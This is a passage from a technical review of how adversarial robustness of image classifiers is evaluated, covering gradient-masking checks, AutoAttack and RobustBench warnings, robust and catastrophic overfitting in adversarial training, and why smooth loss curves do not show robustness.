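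The other, by Yang and colleagues, uses a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector must accept the planted example, but an attack that doesn't target the detector may still pass because the detector rarely rejects anything. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an input that the detector rejects, which is difficult for such an attack. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

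The test missed the remaining two faulty evaluations, which Zimmermann and colleagues call false positives. The attack in the evaluation by Sen and colleagues was sound, but the evaluators had set it to move images away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label. When the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could correct the mistake. The test cannot reveal this fault because the new classifier always labels the clean image correctly. An evaluator can catch it by checking that no misclassified image becomes correctly classified during an attack.

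The second miss was feature scattering, the defence that also passed the unconstrained attack. Random search succeeded on more than 75 per cent of its test problems, even after Zimmermann and colleagues increased the number of inner points to 9,999, so the test was too easy to distinguish a weak attack from a strong one.

The adversarial examples an attack finds remain valid even if the attack fails a test. For four defences, the improved attacks greatly reduced robust accuracy but still scored below 0.95. These low scores suggest that a better attack might find more adversarial examples, so the evaluator should doubt the remaining robust accuracy.

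The test is easiest to apply to networks with a linear last layer, which include most standard classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it for an ensemble and for a classifier that compares features with fixed prototypes, but they expect it to be difficult to apply to classifiers based on generative models. Some attacks also need changes. For example, AutoAttack uses the DLR loss, which requires a third-largest logit, so it cannot run unaltered on the new classifier, which has only two logits.

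### AutoAttack's own warnings

AutoAttack has its own automatic checks. Its developers added them in September 2021 for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Pintor and colleagues mention AutoAttack's warnings for random behaviour and zero gradients, which overlap with their own first two indicators.

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses another check, which marks a result as potentially unreliable when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, finds many adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed. This automates the second warning sign from Athalye and colleagues. The check correctly flagged k-winners-take-all, for which Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the other attacks had finished. Thirty restarts of Square Attack then reduced accuracy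 from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent.

The check gives no warning if Square Attack fails along with the other attacks. RobustBench lists two networks with MeanSparse, an operator that removes small variations in a network's internal values. Their accuracy was 75.28 and 72.08 per cent under AutoAttack, but fell to 73.10 and 68.94 per cent under APGD with BPDA. The leaderboard flags neither result.

Randomness can cause larger errors in robustness evaluation. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that mask their gradients even though they are fully differentiable. Square Attack is partly effective against a single such network, but it fails against an ensemble that chooses among several at random. These ensembles had AutoAttack scores close to the best known on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. AutoAttack warns users about random models, but the alternative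 version it suggests uses only gradient-based attacks, which masking can defeat.

Croce and colleagues avoid some of these problems by excluding three kinds of model from RobustBench: models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random outputs and models that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. They argue that no standard attack is reliable for such models, so each needs an adaptive attack. These exclusions do not protect an evaluator who uses AutoAttack on such a model outside RobustBench.

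### Measuring the degree of masking

The indicators and AutoAttack's warnings give yes-or-no answers. Gomes proposed metrics that measure how much a network masks its gradients. Two of them correlated best with the usual signs of masking:

- **FGSM–PGD cosine similarity** compares the direction of a one-step attack with that of a ten-step attack. A low value means that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the direction that raises the loss.
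- **PGD collinearity** is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations from successive PGD iterations. A low value means that the attack keeps having to correct its course.

A third metric, linearisation error, compares the logit that the gradient predicts at a nearby point with the actual logit. Gomes reported these values for a budget of 8/255, where it applies:

| Network | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
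|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with PGD, ε = 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Carmon | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 66.5% | 57.0% |
| Feature scattering | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 | 76.0% | 39.0% |
| Trained with FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 11.28 | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 without a defence | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 43.0% | 0.0% |

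Both similarity metrics separate the first two networks from the next three, which Gomes had identified as masking their gradients. They also separate mild from severe masking and require far less computation than AutoAttack.

The undefended network in the last row has the lowest similarity scores in the table, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0 per cent, so its gradients were useful to an attacker. A low score therefore shows that the loss surface is strongly curved, which does not always stop an iterative attack. The scores are informative only for comparing networks claimed to have some robustness. Gomes adds that the scores depend on the architecture, so an evaluator first needs a reference value from a reliably robust network of the same type.

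The evidence for these metrics is also partly circular. Gomes identified masking mainly from large gaps between one-step and stronger attacks, and then tested metrics that compare one-step and multi-step directions. A network that sends both attacks in the same wrong direction could get a high similarity score. The preprint contains drafting notes, including one about whether to keep a paragraph on the metrics' limits, so its thresholds and rankings need confirmation from other work.

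Even so, the similarity metrics revealed a fault in feature scattering that the unconstrained attack and the binarisation test had both missed. Its scores were well below those of the other robust networks, apart from adversarial interpolation. AutoAttack revealed the same fault more directly, by finding adversarial examples that PGD had missed for 28.5 per cent of the test images.

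## Reading the loss curves of adversarial training

The indicators and planted tests apply to an attack on a finished network. Adversarial training also produces a loss curve, and a paper may cite a fall in that curve as evidence that the network became robust. The curve shows the average loss that the training attack reached on training images, so it can also fall because the attack got worse or because the network memorised those images.

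### Why the training loss can fall

Let T be the adversarial training loss, W_train the average worst-case loss on the training images, and W_new the average worst-case loss on new images. Then

T = W_new − (W_new − W_train) − (W_train − T).

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which grows when the network memorises its training images. The second is the training attack's obscurity, its shortfall from the worst case. Some invented numbers show that T alone cannot separate the causes:

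| | Worst-case loss on new images | Generalisation gap | Obscurity | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| The network becomes more robust | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The network memorises | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The training attack stops working | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Running the training attack on held-out images exposes memorisation. If the training attack is failing, a stronger attack on the same images can show this, but it reveals only the additional loss that the stronger attack finds.

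### Solutions that disable the attack

Training can itself make the attack fail. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues point out that training against a one-step attack has at least two very different kinds of ideal solution. In one, no allowed change produces a high loss. The other, which they call degenerate, satisfies the following condition, as *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes it out:

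L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here x_FGSM is the image that the one-step attack produces. The training loss is close to zero in both cases, so minimising it does not favour the robust solution.

A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Let δ be the change to the pixel as a share of the budget, from −1 to 1, and let the loss be 0.5 + 0.2δ − 0.6δ³. At the clean image the slope is +0.2, so FGSM moves the pixel to +1, where the loss is 0.1. This makes the input easier to classify than the clean image, whose loss is 0.5. The worst allowed change is −1, where the loss is 0.9. Small steps from the clean image also increase δ and stop near a loss of 0.54, but a run that starts at −0.5 decreases δ and reaches the maximum.

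Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of this in real networks. One-step attacks on adversarially trained networks produced examples that even undefended networks classified easily. If the training had only taught the network to resist these examples, they should still have fooled other networks. An evaluator can repeat this test with little compute by running the training attack's examples through an undefended network.

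### Robust overfitting

Memorisation is the usual explanation for a falling training loss when the attack still works. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. They reduced the learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Robust accuracy against PGD-10 peaked at 56.8 per cent shortly after the first reduction. The training loss kept falling, but robust accuracy had dropped to 48.6 per cent by the end of training.

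They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. These are their results for ℓ∞ budgets, converted from error rates:

| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Overfitting shows up in the curve of adversarial loss or accuracy on images outside the training set. Early stopping uses that curve to keep the weights from before performance on those images declines. It does not eliminate the overfitting, but no other single method that Rice and colleagues tested did much better. They used the test set to pick the best epoch, which makes the results in the "best" column slightly optimistic. An evaluator should use separate validation images to pick it.

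Early stopping also changes comparisons between training methods. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6 per cent, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over ordinary PGD training. With early stopping, ordinary PGD training reached 56.8 per cent. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES until the loss converged, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9 to 49.4 per cent. A comparison is fair only if the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) is chosen by the same rule for both methods.

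Rice and colleagues tried learning-rate schedules with smaller or more gradual reductions. These schedules made the training curves smoother, but robust overfitting still occurred, and every schedule lowered the peak robust accuracy.

Loss and accuracy on held-out images can also diverge. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found that adversarial test loss rose more sharply than the error rate, to around 4. A classifier that gave all ten CIFAR-10 labels equal probability would have a loss of 2.30. The main cause was an extremely high loss on images that the network already misclassified, where further increases in loss cannot lower accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full confidence in the correct label, reduced the rise in test loss without a similar gain in robust accuracy. An evaluator should therefore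 log both loss and accuracy. PGD is suitable for the loss curve, but AutoAttack is not, because it stops at the first adversarial example instead of maximising cross-entropy.

The cause of robust overfitting is still uncertain. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose that networks first learn features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later abandon them. A shared feature helps rule out classes that lack it, but it also raises the scores of wrong classes that have it, so dropping it lowers the training loss. In their 200-epoch run, the network was most robust at epoch 108 and relied on shared features more then than at the end. Overfitting was also worse at larger perturbation budgets, up to the 8/255 they tested. The evidence fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that the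 network may also memorise individual images.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting takes many epochs, whereas catastrophic overfitting can destroy almost all robustness within one. The name comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, who wanted to replace expensive PGD training with one-step training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

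| Starting point of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The collapsed network in the last row has the highest clean accuracy. Both collapsed networks had trained on a narrow set of perturbations. A step of 8/255 from the clean image, or of 16/255 from anywhere within the budget, always moves a pixel to the edge of its range if its gradient is not zero. Smaller steps from a random point also reach the interior of that range. Stopping early preserved 38.86 per cent robust accuracy for the network in the first row, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14 per cent.

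A random start makes collapse less likely but does not always prevent it. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with random starts at a budget of 16/255, and it collapsed in epoch 13. At the end of training, it correctly classified 76.62 per cent of FGSM examples and none of the PGD-10 examples.

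Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), used a penalty to keep the gradient consistent across the allowed region. Their measure, GradAlign, is the cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a randomly shifted copy:

GradAlign = cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) ), with each entry of η drawn uniformly from −ε to ε.

If the gradient points the same way throughout the region, a one-step attack is nearly as strong as a ten-step one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented collapse, even at larger perturbation budgets, by adding a penalty that is a multiple of 1 − GradAlign, although training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. *SORA* (2026) gives 0.2 as the recommended multiplier for the two CIFAR datasets.

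Testing on held-out images does not reveal this kind of overfitting if the evaluator uses the same attack as in training. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a network trained with FGSM collapsed around epoch 13. Its FGSM accuracy suddenly rose on both training and test images, while its PGD-10 accuracy on test images fell.

### A collapse measured every hundred batches

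Training logs with one entry per epoch are too coarse to show how the collapse unfolds. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. In the per-epoch log, PGD-10 accuracy on validation images falls from 45 to 0.5 per cent in a single epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches (an epoch has about 383 batches of 128 images).

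Between the last healthy checkpoint and the next one, the network changed as follows:

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD-10 direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

If both attacks moved every pixel by the full budget, a cosine of 0.82 would mean that they moved 91 per cent of pixels in the same direction. At a cosine of zero, they would do so for half the pixels, which is no better than chance.

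At first, the gradient at the clean image seems to be a good guide to the worst direction, so FGSM produces useful training examples. Over 200 to 300 batches, the one-step direction drifts away from the multi-step direction, and the cosine between them, averaged over three runs, falls from 0.79 to 0.32. PGD-10 accuracy then collapses within about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. After that, FGSM no longer seems to harm the network, so the network is in effect training on clean images and its clean accuracy rises.

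Images with a small margin tend to fail first. Of the images that were robust at the start of the window, 16 per cent failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The median clean margin was 1.02 for these early failures and 1.62 for the others. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48. However, tracking low-margin images separately did not give an earlier alarm.

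Pan also kept an exponential moving average of the weights, updated after each batch as 0.9995 times the old average plus 0.0005 times the current weights. This average reflects roughly the last five epochs, and it kept 44 to 46 per cent PGD-10 accuracy throughout the collapse. To measure how the loss differs between the averaged weights w̄ and the current weights w, Pan tested points on the line between them:

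w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), for α from 0 to 1.

Pan followed a path between the checkpoints in each of twelve pairs, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and reran the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5 per cent along every path. On the six paths from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69 to 77 per cent of its starting value. Most of the fall began 60 to 80 per cent of the way along. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end than at the robust end.

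Pan's explanation follows from how gradient descent works. The expected update along a direction v is −η⟨∇L, v⟩, where η is the learning rate and L the training loss. If the loss is flat along v, the update is close to zero, so training does not push the weights back towards the robust region.

The 7.5 per cent calls for caution because Pan trained with a label smoothing of 0.4. Under the usual convention, this sets the target probability at 0.64 for the correct label and 0.04 for each of the other nine, so the loss can't fall below 1.44. Equal probabilities for all labels give a loss of 2.30, which leaves a useful range of only 0.86. At a loss of 1.8, for example, a change of 7.5 per cent is 0.135, or 16 per cent of that range. Robust accuracy, by contrast, can fall by 100 per cent.

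The path also runs between averaged and current weights, so it does not show the training loss that would have been logged over time. That loss may well drop at the collapse, since other researchers saw FGSM accuracy on training images jump. Either a flat or a falling loss curve would look normal, since the first suggests convergence and the second progress.

The explanation is also incomplete for the network that Pan measured. It treats the movement of the weights as random noise, but Pan says that plain FGSM training has a persistent drift that eventually moves the average too. The nearly flat training loss does not identify the cause of this drift. Zhao and colleagues propose instead that FGSM perturbations come to carry a hidden pattern that reveals the correct class, similar to the trigger in a backdoor attack. The two explanations may be compatible, since the first describes how the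 weights move and the second describes what the network learned.

A weak attack can make a network look robust during the collapse. Robust accuracy measured with PGD-3, using steps of 2/255, rose to 86 per cent while PGD-10 accuracy collapsed. Three steps move a pixel by at most 6/255, so this attack cannot reach the edge of the perturbation budget from the clean image. The 86 per cent is also higher than the clean accuracy just after the collapse, which was 80 per cent. If an attack keeps any successful input, including the clean image, the robust accuracy it measures cannot exceed the clean accuracy of the same network.

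### When the training curve does fluctuate

Some research links collapse to visible irregularities in training. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports a correlation between training loss and catastrophic overfitting, and proposes a loss function that keeps the losses within a narrower range. *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* (2023) proposes making convergence smoother to prevent collapse. Pan and Yao (2026) tested that approach independently in *FastAT Benchmark*, which compares more than 20 training methods under identical conditions. Over three runs, FGSM with random starts averaged 43.09 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. The version with smoother convergence averaged 48.64 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points.

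The improvement suggests that irregular convergence contributes to instability or shares a cause with it. It does not show that a smooth curve is safe, because the smoother method changes the training itself. Smoothing the plotted curve afterwards would not make training more stable.

The clearest examples of irregular training come from sparse attacks, which may change only a few pixels but by any amount. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against a one-step sparse attack. Clean accuracy fluctuated widely throughout training, and robust accuracy under a strong sparse attack was 0.0 per cent, compared with 36.2 per cent when they trained with 20 steps. They also found that small changes to the weights caused abrupt changes in the adversarial loss, and that the gradient with respect to the weights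 was unstable in runs that collapsed.

Training with a 20-step attack also collapsed when each attack continued past the first misclassification, but succeeded when each attack stopped there. The one-step attack perturbed the wrong pixels, so changing the size of its perturbations did not help.

Zhong and colleagues contrast this behaviour with training under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, where within a few batches a network's accuracy becomes near-perfect against one-step attacks and falls to zero against multi-step attacks. Their evidence therefore does not contradict Pan's. A sudden fluctuation in the loss, clean accuracy or weight gradient is a good reason to run a stronger attack, but its absence is weak evidence that one is unnecessary, particularly for ℓ∞ training.

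### Comparing the warning signs

A useful sign should appear before the collapse, or at least before the evaluator selects a checkpoint, and should stay quiet in healthy runs. The available measures differ on both counts:

| Measure | Behaviour at collapse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | May stay flat or fall | Looks like normal progress |
| Accuracy against the training attack | Jumps, often to the level of clean accuracy or above it | Appears only at the collapse |
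| Gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy | Widens | Pan saw gaps of 15 points in healthy runs |
| PGD-10 accuracy on validation images | Falls sharply | Usually too late to give advance warning |
| Cosine between one-step and multi-step directions | Falls 200–300 batches earlier | A log with one entry per epoch can miss it |

The cosine is the only measure in the table with evidence of advance warning. Gomes used the same comparison on finished networks. Pan also reports that the cosine's variance rose by a factor of 150 to 280 over the last 3,000 batches before collapse, but only two runs had measurements detailed enough to calculate this. Per-epoch statistics of this kind gave a warning in only three of 11 runs that collapsed. GradAlign may be an alternative that takes less compute because it needs no multi-step attack, though its published use is as a training penalty, not an alarm.

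A drop in validation accuracy is a late but clear sign of collapse. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, PGD-10 accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its previous best. In every collapse that Pan used to set the alarm threshold, it was at least 9.6 points below by the first abnormal epoch. Pan set the threshold at 8 points and replaced the current weights with their moving average whenever accuracy fell further than that.

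The reset worked with a particular one-step method whose average stays robust during a collapse, but it failed with plain FGSM training. Two of four runs of the one-step method collapsed without the reset. None of the four runs with it collapsed, and their AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45 per cent. As Pan notes, four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. On one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch, and the final accuracy was 7.94 per cent instead of 50.61.

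Two collapsed networks show why the evaluator should not rely on one measure. The first had 43.2 per cent accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images but only 7.5 per cent under AutoAttack. Its low cosine of 0.055 would have revealed the collapse. The second had 59.2 per cent accuracy under PGD-10 and a healthy cosine of 0.854, but only 25.6 per cent accuracy under PGD-50 on test images.

Pan concludes that the second network had memorised the validation distribution and that no measurement on validation images could have revealed the failure. That is hard to accept without another test, because the comparison changes both the images and the number of attack steps, and the attack may explain the difference. Running PGD-50 on the validation images would settle the question. The network's clean accuracy of 92.6 per cent, about 12 points above that of healthy networks trained by the same method,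 should also have prompted a stronger attack.

### Which curves to log, and how often

Pan and Yao's protocol is a good minimum. For CIFAR-10, they set aside 1,000 training images for validation before training and keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images. According to Pan, they validate once per epoch. They then test the chosen checkpoint with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50, AutoAttack and another strong attack, and repeat the procedure with three random seeds.

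These four methods from their CIFAR-10 results illustrate why the final tests matter. The figures are means and standard deviations over three runs:

| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE (one-step) | 50.74 ± 3.46% | 47.19 ± 8.82% | 32.46 ± 25.27% |
| SSAT (one-step) | 52.40 ± 0.45% | 51.46 ± 0.57% | 38.33 ± 1.55% |
| LIET (one-step) | 56.69 ± 0.18% | 55.97 ± 0.19% | 49.99 ± 0.15% |
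| PGD training with averaged weights | 55.05 ± 0.34% | 54.17 ± 0.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

ELLE's AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 25.27 points across three runs, so the best and worst were at least 43 points apart. Under PGD-10 the same three networks differed by at most 7 points, so at least one had probably collapsed without a clear sign in the accuracy used to select it. With SSAT the problem is consistent across runs, and 40 extra PGD steps reveal less than one point of a 14-point gap, so a different attack is needed on at least some validation images.

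For one-step training, an evaluator could extend this protocol as follows:

- **Every batch:** record the adversarial training loss, the accuracy on attacked and clean versions of the batch, and the size of the gradient with respect to the weights. Attacked accuracy above clean accuracy is an immediate reason to investigate.
- **Every 50 batches:** measure the cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions on one batch. This gives four to six readings during the decline that Pan observed.
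- **Every epoch:** run PGD-10 on the validation images and on an equal number of fixed training images, and record loss and accuracy for both. If only the validation results get worse, the likely cause is robust overfitting. If both get worse while accuracy against the training attack holds or rises, the training attack is failing.
- **Before selecting a checkpoint:** run PGD-50 with restarts and AutoAttack on validation images for the leading candidates.

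The regular checks add little computation. FGSM training needs two gradient computations per image, one for the attack and one for the weights, or about 98,000 per epoch for 49,000 images. PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images adds 10,000, and the cosine check adds about 11 per cent. Multi-step training needs more computation, so the same checks add a smaller share. For PGD training, where the main risk is robust overfitting, the per-epoch curves are usually enough.

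Measuring a training run can also change it. Pan found that adding checks between batches changed which runs collapsed, because the checks altered the sequence of random numbers that training used. Giving the checks a separate random-number generator avoids this. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales internal values with stored statistics, those statistics need to be recomputed for averaged weights. Pan's averaged networks performed no better than chance until they had new statistics, computed from 4,096 training images.

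## Why smooth curves do not show that a model is robust

A loss curve can expose a bad evaluation. It is tempting to read it the other way as well, and to take a smooth curve as a sign that the model is robust. The reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. If the attack loss rises smoothly and settles, the gradients are probably informative.
2. If the gradients are informative, a gradient-based attack probably finds the harmful inputs within the budget.
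3. If the attack finds most of those inputs, measured robust accuracy is close to accuracy under the worst allowed change.

Each step has exceptions, but even if all three hold, they only justify trusting the measured accuracy, which may still be low. A good attack on a weak model produces a smooth curve and a robust accuracy of zero.

### Two sound evaluations with opposite results

Pintor and colleagues included two baselines in their test of the six failure indicators: an undefended Wide-ResNet and an adversarially trained network. They attacked both with 100 PGD steps of size 0.03 on the cross-entropy loss. Both attacks converged smoothly and no indicator fired. The table sets these results beside the original evaluation of ensemble diversity, the defence whose ten-step attack was too short:

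| Network | Indicators that fired | Accuracy under the attack | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 0% | – |
| Adversarially trained | None | 48% | – |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained attack failure | 48% | 0% |

The two baselines had equally clean diagnostics, although their accuracies differed by 48 points. The adversarially trained network and the ensemble had the same measured accuracy, and only the diagnostics gave a reason to doubt the ensemble's result.

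A linear classifier can have smooth loss curves without being robust. Suppose the margin between two labels is a linear function of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the margin on the clean image is 4. If we ignore the limits of the pixel scale, the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. At ε = 8/255, the margin falls by 0.96 to 3.04 if every weight has size 0.01, so the answer stays correct, but it falls by 4.82 if every weight has size 0.05, which makes the answer wrong.

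Both attacks run smoothly because the gradient never changes direction in either case. A steady gradient does not make a model robust, since robustness depends on how large the gradient is compared with the clean margin.

### What the curves of Mądry and colleagues supported

Besides smooth loss curves, Mądry and colleagues cited the similar final losses of their 100,000 restarts per image as evidence that PGD is a good stand-in for any attack that uses only gradients. If so many separate searches reach about the same loss, another gradient search will probably reach it too. Durgule summarises their claim as PGD being a "universal" first-order adversary.

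The final losses were also clustered when the attack was run on ordinary networks, though at a much higher level. The evidence about the network was therefore how high the losses were, since the clustering reflected the attack.

Croce and Hein later tested the same CIFAR-10 defence with AutoAttack and found its accuracy less than two points below the original PGD-20 figure, which supports this reading.

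If none of 100,000 random starts reaches a much higher loss, then with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about three starting points in 100,000 lead to a missed peak. But a space with thousands of dimensions can still contain peaks that attacks reach from even fewer starting points. For example, an attack might find a peak only if it starts in the correct half of the range for each of 20 particular pixels. About one starting point in a million qualifies, so 100,000 random restarts would all miss the peak 91 per cent of the time.

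A falling loss during adversarial training is evidence that ordinary training methods can make progress on the min-max problem, which might have been too hard to optimise. It does not show how the network will perform on new images or against a stronger attack.

### What an average loss leaves out

A low loss is better evidence of robustness than a smooth loss curve. With two labels, the model classifies an input correctly exactly when the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss within the perturbation budget is below that value, the model is robust on that input.

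Published curves usually show an average over many inputs, however, and the average can hide the number of errors. Each of these invented test sets has two labels and a mean loss of 2:

| Losses after the attack | Mean loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 on every input | 2 | 0% |
| 4 on half the inputs, 0 on the other half | 2 | 50% |
| 20 on a tenth of the inputs, 0 on the rest | 2 | 90% |

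With ten labels, the mean loss is even less informative. A loss of 2 means that the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.135. If the other nine labels split the rest equally, each has a probability of 0.096 and the model's prediction is correct. A mean loss of 2 is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent.

A small mean loss does limit the share of inputs that the model misclassifies. When the model misclassifies an input, it assigns some other label at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct label then has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69, however many labels there are. The share of misclassified inputs therefore cannot exceed the mean loss divided by 0.69. If the mean loss is 0.44, at most 63 per cent of inputs are misclassified, so the accuracy could be anything above 37 per cent.

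In the CIFAR-10 networks of Stutz and colleagues, reducing mean adversarial test loss also raised robust accuracy when the loss was below about 2.3, the value for uniform guessing. Above that value, reducing the loss had little effect on robust accuracy.

Label smoothing and label noise, for example, give the network the same training target on average, and both reduced the loss during robust overfitting. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.8 per cent with label smoothing and 43.8 per cent with label noise, compared with 37.2 per cent for ordinary adversarial training.

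### Similar loss curves in a study of attack trajectories

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) tests whether attack trajectories can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Durgule trained one copy of the network on clean images and two on an equal mixture of clean and PGD-20 losses, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with a budget of 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

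To measure robust accuracy, Durgule ran PGD-20 on all 10,000 test images with three random restarts and steps of a quarter of the budget:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD-20, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD-20, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The trajectories came from separate runs. For each network, Durgule took 3,000 images that the network classified correctly, ran the attack once on each image from a random starting point, and recorded the loss, the cosine between successive gradients, and the step at which the network first misclassified the image.

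On the network trained with clean images, the loss rose quickly and most failures came at the first step. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with mean final losses of 0.388 and 0.440 and areas under the curves that differed by about 13.7 per cent. They differed more clearly in when their failures occurred. Failures of the network trained at 0.1 were scattered over the run, whereas the distribution for the network trained at 0.2 had a large spike at the last step because many images survived the whole attack. Durgule compares the similar loss curves with the 60-point difference in robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 and concludes that mean loss does not reliably indicate robustness.

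The comparison mixes two budgets. The published loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. At that budget, the networks have similar loss curves and similar accuracies, as an evaluator would hope.

Durgule also recorded trajectories at ε = 0.2 but does not present them. The accuracies suggest that the loss curves would separate there. At that budget, the network trained at 0.1 correctly classifies only about a tenth of the images it originally got right. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so the mean loss must be at least about 0.63, well above the final loss of either network at ε = 0.1.

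Failure timing also has an advantage over mean loss in predicting robust accuracy, because it already includes that result. The share of originally correct images that survive to the last step, multiplied by clean accuracy, is roughly robust accuracy. Failure timing still adds information about the images that fail, but the scattered failures involve a minority of images. At ε = 0.1, about 85 per cent of the originally correct images survived on one network and 89 per cent on the other. The timing also depends on the step size.

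The gradient measurements are better evidence for Durgule's conclusion. At the first step, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.758 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 on the network trained at 0.2. The attack's direction was much steadier on the first network, but the second was slightly more robust at the same budget, so ranking the two by smoothness would have put them in the wrong order.

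The low cosine also casts some doubt on the 68.24 per cent because it might be a sign of masked gradients, and Durgule left AutoAttack to future work. Durgule tested one small architecture on one dataset, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. Durgule repeated the experiments with three random seeds but gives one figure per network, so it is unclear how much of the 2.3-point difference at ε = 0.1 comes from variation between training runs.

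### Smooth runs that miss the worst case

A smooth curve often shows that the measurement is valid, whatever the accuracy, but not always, because a smooth loss surface can have more than one peak. The one-pixel example from the previous section has such a surface. A run of small steps from the clean image produces a smooth curve there, but converges to the wrong peak.

For logit pairing, the loss surface would have been a useful warning. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained ImageNet networks to produce similar logits for a clean image and its attacked copy. They reported 27.9 per cent accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 1.5 per cent for earlier work. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran a longer targeted attack and reduced accuracy to 0.6 per cent. They also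 plotted the loss around individual images and found a bumpier surface than an ordinary network's.

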